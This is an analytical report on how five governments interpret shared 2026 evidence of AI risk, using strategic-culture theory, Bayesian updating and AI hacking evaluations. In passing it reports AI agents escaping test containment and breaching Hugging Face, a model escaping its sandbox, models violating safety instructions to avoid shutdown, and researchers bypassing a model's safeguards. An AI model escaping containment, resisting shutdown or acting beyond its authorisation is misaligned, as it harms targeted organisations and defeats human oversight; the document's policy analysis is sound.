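# How the United States, China, the European Union, India and the Gulf states interpret the same evidence of AI risk

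## What strategic culture means and how it could change a government's view of AI risk

In the study of war and diplomacy, a state's strategic culture is the set of lasting beliefs its officials use to judge threats and choose responses. These beliefs grow out of the state's history and institutions. Scholars first used the term to explain why Soviet and American planners thought differently about nuclear weapons. It is relevant to AI because many governments now have much of the same evidence about what advanced AI systems can do, but their officials disagree about what it means. In this report, a finding is a published or shared result about what these systems can do, and a reading is what officials say a finding means and what they conclude their government should do about it. Readings differ between Washington, Beijing, Brussels, New Delhi, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, and strategic culture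 is one possible reason.

Two governments can appear to interpret a warning about AI in the same way but have different reasons. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Two days later President Donald Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also described himself as a sufficient guardrail. The same day the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Both men dismissed the warnings, but only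 Trump denied the danger. Guo objected to rivalry, probably because Amodei had also described China's advantages in AI as a possible threat to US national security, a remark mentioned in the Russian-language version, Xinhua's *Нагнетание страха лишь помешает эффективному глобальному управлению ИИ* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) even grouped China with Europe among the worried.

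### From Soviet nuclear doctrine to a general idea

In the 1970s American strategists looked for ways to keep a nuclear war small. The United States would strike a few military targets, hold back the rest of its arsenal as a threat, and expect the Soviet Union to respond with similar restraint. The plan depended on Soviet commanders recognising American restraint. Jack Snyder (1977), in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, doubted that they would. He traced a distinctively Soviet approach to strategy to historical, institutional and political causes, and argued that American doctrines of limited war conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs. Snyder used "strategic culture" to mean the ideas, trained emotional responses and habits that members of a country's strategic community learn through instruction and imitating one another.

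Snyder attached three caveats. The evidence about Soviet doctrine was ambiguous. Even deep beliefs could change slowly as technology and other circumstances changed. And in a crisis, the temptations and constraints of the moment might influence decisions regardless of doctrine.

These caveats probably matter more for AI than they did for nuclear weapons. By 1977 both superpowers had been developing nuclear doctrine for three decades. No state has beliefs that old about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If culture affects how officials interpret a finding about such a model, it must do so through older beliefs about other subjects, such as foreign dependence, the state's duty to keep order, or what earlier technology did for the country.

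### Gray, Johnston and the problem of testing

Scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about what strategic culture includes, and the answer determines whether culture can explain anything at all. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who had studied Chinese strategic thought, objected in 1995 that the early writers had included both thought and action in their definition, along with technology, geography, ideology and past behaviour. In *What is the context?* (2003), a review of the debate, Stuart Poore argues that with a definition that broad it is hard to name anything that is not cultural, so nobody can test a cultural explanation against another kind.

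Suppose an analyst says that a government rejected an AI treaty because of its culture, and the evidence for that culture is the government's habit of rejecting treaties. If the government had signed, the analyst could have said it had a culture of signing treaties. Because this explanation fits either decision, it can't be used to predict which one a government will make.

Colin Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, defended the early writers. He admitted that some of them, including himself, may have looked careless about causes and "perilously tautological", but he still thought Johnston's demand was mistaken. He defined culture as the persisting ideas, attitudes, traditions, habits of mind and preferred methods that are more or less specific to a community with its own historical experience. Gray argued that officials cannot step outside their culture when they make decisions,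 so a scholar who separates culture from behaviour is like a doctor who thinks that patients' bodies and minds are entirely separable.

Gray's most useful case is Britain in the First World War. British strategic tradition was maritime, yet Britain sent a mass army to fight on the continent. Gray concedes that the tradition does not explain this choice, but he argues that it explains why the role felt so foreign to the British and that it influenced how they carried it out. He thinks scholars do better to use culture to interpret observed behaviour than to try to predict it. Gray (2006) still held this view in *Out of the Wilderness*, where he wrote that culture's principal function is "to make sense of the world for us".

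Gray and Johnston agreed on more than their tone suggests. In his reply, *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), Johnston grants that strategic cultures help to explain how groups think and act over the use of force, and that they are more than by-products of material power. But Gray, as Poore points out, lets geography and other outside pressures overrule cultural preference, as they did in the British case. Some causes must then lie outside culture, and Johnston is entitled to ask which kind explains the outcome. Poore would solve this problem by going further than Gray and treating culture as "context all the way down", so that geography and weapons have no meaning apart from the culture that interprets them. Poore accepts that this makes the theory a tautology. Johnston's approach has a problem too, because a scholar who tests two cultures against each other must first say what each essentially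 consists of, which comes close to the national-character writing that Johnston dislikes.

Poore's remedy does not suit a comparison of governments. If culture gives meaning to everything, it cannot explain why one government regulates frontier models and another declines to, and no evidence could ever favor a simpler explanation, such as money. Gray's argument is still useful as advice on reading government statements, because someone who brings American assumptions to an Indian or Chinese statement will often misunderstand it. But anyone who claims that culture *caused* a government's interpretation should meet Johnston's standard, which requires evidence for the belief from a source other than the decision it supposedly explains.

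Johnston (2023) has since suggested, in a set of lecture slides titled *Caveat Emptor*, looking for such evidence in metaphors, historical analogies (Munich, Vietnam, China's "century of humiliation") and statements about cause and effect that officials always make or never make. A strategic culture consists of answers to three questions: how common conflict is in human affairs, how well violence works, and how far one side's gain is the other's loss. The last question applies to AI almost unchanged. Officials who think they lose whatever a rival gains will see a proposed slowdown as a trap more readily than officials who think both sides could gain.

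Johnston also warns in the slides against assuming that a country has a single strategic culture, a mistake that any comparison between countries could make. He finds elements of several in China alone: one in which conflict is everywhere and zero-sum, an ordinary power politics that allows for some shared interests, and a more liberal outlook in which development benefits everyone and institutions can contain conflict. Each could dominate at a given time. Analysts who ignore this fall into what he calls "maximum difference imaging", the assumption that the other side must think in a wholly alien way, and he considers US-China relations especially prone to it. He advises describing what a country's decision-makers currently believe and avoiding sentences that begin "Chinese strategic culture is".

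### Why the same evidence can look different

The classic account of how beliefs affect the reading of a particular piece of evidence is political scientist Robert Jervis's 1976 book on perception in international politics. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) had already presented its central idea, that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold, and so tend to perceive what they expect. The effect grows with the ambiguity of the data and with people's confidence in their theory.

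Jervis drew partly on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour for their suit. People needed to see these cards for longer than normal ones to recognise them, and some at first mistook them for normal cards. The problem is worse in foreign affairs because the evidence almost always permits several interpretations. Jervis compares it to looking at a ball with one eye, when a nearby golf ball and a distant basketball can produce the same pattern on the retina.

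Many findings about AI are ambiguous in this way. When a model deceives its testers in an artificial test, an official might interpret this as an early sign of loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system), an ordinary product defect, or an effect of how the testers built the test. The test result alone may not show which interpretation is correct.

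Not all of this is irrational. Jervis argues that nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and that it would be foolish to drop a well-supported theory whenever an observation doesn't fit it. By his account, Winston Churchill fitted ambiguous evidence about the Nazis to his own hypothesis, just as Neville Chamberlain did, rather than weighing each Nazi action with an open mind. Churchill's hypothesis happened to be right. Still, Jervis thinks decision-makers err more often by keeping a view too long than by giving it up too easily.

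However, showing that officials see what they expect does not show that their expectations come from culture. An official may expect little from AI warnings because of a national tradition, a recent briefing or earlier warnings that came to nothing. For an expectation to count as cultural, officials would have to share it widely, and it would have to outlast particular leaders.

### Four places where readings can part

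Officials in two capitals can read the same report of a test in which a frontier model breaks into a computer network without human help, and disagree at four points.

Officials in different governments who read the same evidence may be looking for different harms. One thinks about an AI system acting outside human control, another about criminals, and a third about a foreign company owning the model. Even if they agree on the harm, they may disagree about how likely it is or how serious it would be. An official whose government deeply fears unrest, for example, will consider a week of disrupted services a more serious loss than a colleague elsewhere does. Officials who agree on all of this may still face different drawbacks to acting.

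Culture can most obviously affect which harms a government focuses on and how much weight it gives them. But it can also affect how likely a harm looks, in the way Jervis describes, and even how burdensome a safeguard seems. Admitting foreign inspectors to a national laboratory costs little money, but it may be a heavy burden to officials who prize technological sovereignty, the ability to use and govern a technology without another state's permission.

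How likely a harm looks after a new finding depends on how likely it looked before. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a finding is four times as likely to turn up if a certain danger is real as if it is not. Officials who began at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, would move to odds of 4 to 49, which is a probability of 4/53, or about 7.5%. Officials who began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 4 to 4, or 50%. The table continues the example with more findings of the same strength, each independent of the others.

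| Findings received | Officials who began at 2% | Officials who began at 20% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | 18 |
| 1 | 7.5% | 50% | 42 |
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 55 |
| 3 | 57% | 94% | 37 |
| 4 | 84% | 98% | 15 |

The gap more than doubles after one finding, widens again after the next, and only then starts to close. So when two sets of officials reason correctly from different starting points, their disagreement should grow at first after alarming news, even if neither has ignored any evidence. The table also suggests that strong evidence should eventually bring them together if it keeps coming, so anyone who attributes a lasting disagreement to culture has to explain why this has not happened.

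One answer is that the officials disagree about how strong the evidence is. Suppose some of them suspect that an AI company would be equally likely to publish alarming results whether or not the danger was real, perhaps to hold back competitors. They would multiply their odds by one and stay at 20% or 2%, however many such results arrived. Jervis would not call this illogical either, since people who already think a source is hostile have reason to distrust its claims.

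### When a government will pay for safety

A risk estimate is how likely and how harmful officials take a danger to be. A contribution to safety is what their state gives up or pays to reduce a danger that others share: money, access, information, rules or delay. A simple condition connects them. A state that counts only its own gains and losses will contribute if

p × L × r > c

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss to that state if it happens, r is the share of the risk that the state's own action would remove, and c is what the action costs. L and c must be in the same units.

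Suppose p is 0.1, L is 100 and r is 0.05 (again, illustrative numbers). The benefit of acting is then 0.1 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.5. A state whose cost is 0.3 contributes and a state whose cost is 0.8 does not, even though their officials hold the same view of the danger.

The state whose officials see more danger can even be the one that refuses to contribute. With L and r unchanged, the state with the cost of 0.3 contributes whenever its officials put the danger above 6%, and the state with the cost of 0.8 only when they put it above 16%. The second state would therefore refuse if its officials believed in a 15% chance of catastrophe, while the first would contribute if its officials believed in a 7% chance. Differences in the share r can have the same effect. A state with no frontier developers of its own might remove only 1% of the risk, in which case the benefit falls to 0.1 and even a contribution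 with a cost of 0.3 is not worth making.

The condition omits several reasons to contribute. A state might do so to persuade others to follow, or because its citizens care about losses abroad. There is also the usual case for an agreement: if five states each stood to lose 100, one state's action would be worth 2.5 to the group, well above the cost of 0.8 that stops a state from acting alone. Still, the condition shows that a state can refuse to contribute without having a low estimate of the risk. An observer can therefore infer very little from Guo's remarks about how likely Chinese officials think a catastrophe is. Trump's denial is stronger evidence of a low estimate, although a leader who expects safety measures to be expensive also has a reason to play down the danger in public.

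There are three main alternatives to culture as an explanation for why governments interpret AI risk differently. The first is national interest. Officials favour the interpretation that suits their country's position as a seller or buyer of advanced AI, and would do so whatever their country's history. The second is domestic politics. Leaders say what their voters, donors or party factions want to hear, so a government's interpretation can change with an election or a reshuffle. The third is unequal access to evidence. Some governments test frontier models themselves or receive private briefings, while others see only what companies publish, so officials who seem to disagree about a finding may have seen different evidence.

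## The AI findings that reached all five governments in 2026

In 2026, officials in Washington, Beijing, Brussels, New Delhi and the Gulf capitals could all read the same public documents about advanced AI. Two were broad scientific assessments, published in February and July. Most of the others concerned hacking, probably because it is easy to check whether a model has broken into a computer but hard to check whether it would help someone make a weapon. Governments differed much more in their access to the evidence behind the published summaries.

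### The two shared assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 February, is the second edition of a regular assessment of AI risks that world leaders requested at a summit in Britain in 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the more than 100 experts who contributed. China, the EU, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated members to an advisory panel, which commented on the drafts. The United States declined to back the report and is not listed among the nominating countries.

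Nominating an adviser did not commit a government to the conclusions. The advisers gave only technical feedback, while the writers had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations. The writers used only evidence published before December 2025, so their assessment was two months old when it appeared.

Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI in cyberattacks fairly strong. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI, and one developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion. But nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish. Models lost track of long operations and failed to recover from simple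 errors. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether AI had made attacks more frequent, since better detection would also raise the number of recorded attacks. They also could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

The evidence on biological weapons is clearer about what AI models know than about how much that knowledge would help an attacker. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. But a novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and the ability to carry out complex procedures. Researchers struggle to measure how much a model would help because a realistic study might break national security laws or the treaties against these weapons, so they often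 test models on harmless substitute tasks.

The evidence on loss of control is the most limited. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems are not yet capable of causing it. They add that systems are getting better at relevant skills, such as working autonomously, and that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Officials could quote these passages accurately either to reassure or to warn.

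The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covered a much wider range of topics in its preliminary report of 1 July, including jobs, health, children's rights and the languages that AI systems handle badly. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations (2026). Ten are from EU member states, two each from the United States and China, one each from India and the United Arab Emirates, and none from Saudi Arabia.

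According to the panel, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 was in the United States and 15% was in China. The EU, India and the Gulf states shared the remaining 10% with the rest of the world. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions in all other countries 13.

The panel also cites a study of the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. For leading systems, this length had been doubling every four to seven months. If a system can do a one-hour task today, in two years it would be able to do a task of about 11 hours at the slower rate, or 64 hours (eight working days) at the faster rate. Bengio and colleagues report that the tasks AI agents could do reliably went from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year, which is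 near the slow end of the range or somewhat faster.

The UN panel is more worried about control of AI than Bengio and colleagues were in their February safety report. Its members write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. But governments should not treat the two assessments as independent confirmation of each other, because Bengio chaired the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the report.

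The panel calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the panel's mandate is to assess the science. The panel's first full report should inform a UN meeting in May 2027. Its members mention steps that might help, such as setting up AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced AI models), but they leave the choice to governments. This probably makes the report easier for states with incompatible policies to accept.

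### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, nine weeks after the safety report, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that the company judged too powerful to release publicly without safeguards. The company claimed that, without human help, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. In one demonstration, the model escaped the environment meant to contain it.

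Some specialists suspected that this was partly advertising. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" but thought the people panicking about its implications were right (The Next Web, *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*). Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Mythos may therefore have had a smaller lead than the announcement implied, at least in detecting flaws.

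An independent test of Mythos was valuable, and the UK government was able to run one. Its AI Security Institute had early access to the model, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and had been testing the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier ones. The institute published its results within six days of the announcement (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*).

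The AI Security Institute first gave Mythos short exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos completed 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The second test, The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that the institute thinks would take a human about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

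The simulated company was an easy target because it had no staff watching for intruders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. Mythos failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems.

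Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts could easily be luck, because with 3 successes the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had finished that simulation before.

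The institute also underestimated how fast the cyber capabilities of AI models were growing. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the second estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, although it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

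### The July intrusion and the September warning

The April and May results came from simulated networks, but in July AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide. Hugging Face reported a security incident, and a week later OpenAI said its pre-release models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

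In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explained that it had been measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model used only internally. It had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' real abilities. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described these actions as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

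This is hard to reconcile with the February report. The agents attacked Hugging Face in the real world, although nobody had told them to. An official worried about loss of control could reasonably call this a small, temporary example of it. But people had asked these models to hack something, after removing some of the safeguards. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments, which makes the incident look more like ordinary negligence.

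Both interpretations could be right. A more careful company might well have prevented the intrusion, but safety would then depend on every developer of such models being that careful. Hugging Face reported the incident before OpenAI took responsibility, so there is little doubt that it happened. The explanation of why the agents acted as they did comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how others see the incident.

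Amodei's call in September for AI companies to slow down was a different kind of evidence. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes an American debate that month about whether frontier AI could threaten humanity. No test can settle that question the way it can settle whether a model finishes 32 steps. Amodei presumably knows more about Anthropic's unreleased models than any official does, but officials who suspect a commercial motive have few ways to check what he says.

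### The December test

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weak route into an earlier network, The Last Ones, but planted none in Zero Energy, so models had to find their own. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The times and costs below are from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

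| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The sample is again small, but with 12 successes in 12 attempts, the same 95% interval puts the true success rate above about 74%. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems did not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. By December this was no longer true, at least for simulated networks. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

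Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its technical paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. Automated defences protected the network, but no security team was watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

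OpenAI rates a model Critical, its highest category of cyber risk, if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The institute thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical, and it points in particular to the second condition.

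The security company Irregular was more cautious about the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different targets, and the head start in the British test may explain part of the gap. Irregular also scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% for avoiding detection, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. An attacker would need this skill against a well-run company, but Zero Energy could not test it because no one was watching. The December result is therefore strong evidence that the models can find a way into a hardened network, but weak evidence that they could stay there unnoticed.

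### Who could check the evidence

These results were public, but very few officials could test them. The UN panel found that government experts mostly receive the testing data that developers choose to share, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. An official in New Delhi could read that Mythos had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but without access to the model could not run more attempts or try it on the software that Indian banks use.

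Anthropic decided who got access to Mythos. It briefed the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Commerce Department and senior federal officials before the announcement, and the National Security Agency also received access. About 50 organisations had the model at first, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and all 11 launch partners The Next Web names are American. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries eventually took part, until an American export order in June led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Gordon names Japan and South Korea among the 15, so it is unclear whether European, Indian or Gulf institutions were included. Anthropic does not offer its models in China.

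The EU was unusual in having legal authority to draw on. Farrell argues that the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models, could have gained some oversight of Mythos even before release if Anthropic planned to sell it in the EU. Britain had no such power and relied on the company's goodwill, but it published a test and the EU did not.

Governments without access to Mythos can test open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Gordon rates V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, which completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. The comparison covers general performance, so it may not hold for hacking. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models. If that is right, these governments might be able to examine capabilities similar to those of Mythos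 within six months, but criminals could also use them. The UN panel judges that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of a model once its weights are public.

| Government | Could it test or use Mythos? | Was it briefed? | What could its officials rely on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, the AI Security Institute had early access | Had the model itself | Its own test results |
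| United States | Yes, the National Security Agency had access | Yes, before the announcement | Briefings, direct use and published results |
| Japan and South Korea | Yes, institutions in both countries had access | Unclear | Direct use by those institutions and published results |
| European Union | Unclear; the AI Office had possible legal routes to oversight | Unclear | Published results, and anything obtained privately |
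| India | Unclear | Unclear | Published results, and anything obtained privately |
| Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Unclear | Unclear | Published results, and anything obtained privately |
| China | No, Anthropic does not offer its models there | Unclear | Published results |

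## The United States: keeping the technological lead

American officials in 2026 judged new AI findings mainly by their effect on the top national priority, keeping the country's lead over China. This priority helps explain why the Trump administration rejected most regulation of AI, yet in June ordered an intervention in an AI company's operations. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) calls it the most significant such intervention by the US to date.

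### The case for staying ahead

The officials' argument starts from military power. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over any adversary. He also wrote that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. If he is right, a Chinese lead would give the most capable systems to the people least careful about using them. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and argued that winning would itself help to address the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

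The hacking results are the best evidence for this view. A country whose companies get a model like Claude Mythos Preview first can fix security flaws in its banks and power grids before an adversary has anything similar. It has until its lead runs out to do this, which is three to six months if DeepSeek's estimate is right. A rule that slowed American developers but not Chinese ones would shorten that time.

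An official can believe all this and still take the danger seriously. The condition for contributing to safety, given earlier, is p × L × r > c. If slowing American companies removed 5% of the total risk, but less careful developers then took the lead and added 8%, the share of the risk removed, r, would be −0.03. With p at 0.1 and L at 100, the benefit of slowing down would be −0.3, before subtracting c. With p at 0.2, it would be −0.6. So for someone who accepts these invented numbers for r, a higher risk estimate strengthens the case against slowing down.

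Officials also argue that regulation protects large companies from small ones. In a speech quoted in Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Vice President JD Vance argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents and mean "paralyzing" a very promising technology. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, worries about "regulatory capture" by the biggest AI companies, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Trump instead asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. These complaints are difficult to reconcile, since the same rules can hardly entrench the largest companies and also bankrupt them.

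One major premise of the argument for keeping the lead is that China does not restrain its own developers. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump told CBS China had no such restrictions. This is wrong as a general statement, because China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since 2023, though those rules may do little to slow its frontier developers.

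The other premise is that the United States would slow down alone. ABC News reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported a slower pace in September but asked the government to help with international coordination. If the United States and China slowed equally and each could check on the other, the American lead would not shrink and r would probably be positive. An official who still objected would need a further argument, such as that China would cheat.

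### Declining to back the safety report

In February, before anyone outside Anthropic had tested Mythos, the administration declined to back the International AI Safety Report 2026, although the US Commerce Department had backed the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final one. No official gave a public reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

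Officials may have objected to the report's content, but this seems unlikely to be the only reason, because the report recommends no policies and they had stayed involved long enough to comment on it. Another possible reason is that the administration was leaving international bodies in general. In January it had withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

But the administration did join international statements on AI that suited it. In June the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In July the administration sent an adviser to the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

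The most likely explanation is therefore narrower: officials did not want to endorse a document about risk that other governments could cite in support of regulation. This would also fit their refusal in February 2025 to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. Vance warned at the summit that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", as Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reports. This explanation is still a guess about motives. Officials could accept every finding in the report and still decline to sign it for this reason, so their refusal to endorse it is weak evidence of the administration's risk estimate.

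### June 2026: who may hold the capability

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, officials mostly asked who should get the model and in what order, rather than whether companies should build such models at all or what safeguards every developer should use.

The administration's first response was an executive order, which took two attempts. The White House invited leading AI executives to a signing on 21 May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump pulled out hours beforehand. He said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

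The main change in the final version was probably the government's review period for a model, which fell from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. If the American lead is three to six months, a 90-day review could use up between half and nearly all of it, while a 30-day review would use between a sixth and a third. These figures overstate the loss, because a company can keep developing its next model while officials examine the current one. Still, they may explain why people who cared about the lead would fight over a two-month difference.

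Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out how the system works:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities.
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
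- The government and the developer together choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.
- Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

The test for a covered model concerns hacking only. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or that resisted being shut down, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model is covered, and that it reduces the government's standards agency, NIST, to a consultant. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), is more favourable, describing the order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. Both assessments are fair, because officials created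 a way to see models early, but mainly so that the right organisations could use them first.

Three days later Trump signed the national security memorandum. In it he told security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". He also told them to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary could disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

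The memorandum allows agencies to adopt only AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it, which would cover a model that misbehaves by itself. But Trump was more worried about who controlled the model than about whether anyone could. The specific threat he wrote contract terms against was a supplier that could switch the model off.

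In the third document, a letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and that the department had never before used this legal power against a commercially available AI model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

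A report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards prompted the restrictions. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration. If that is right, officials were denying foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 security executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

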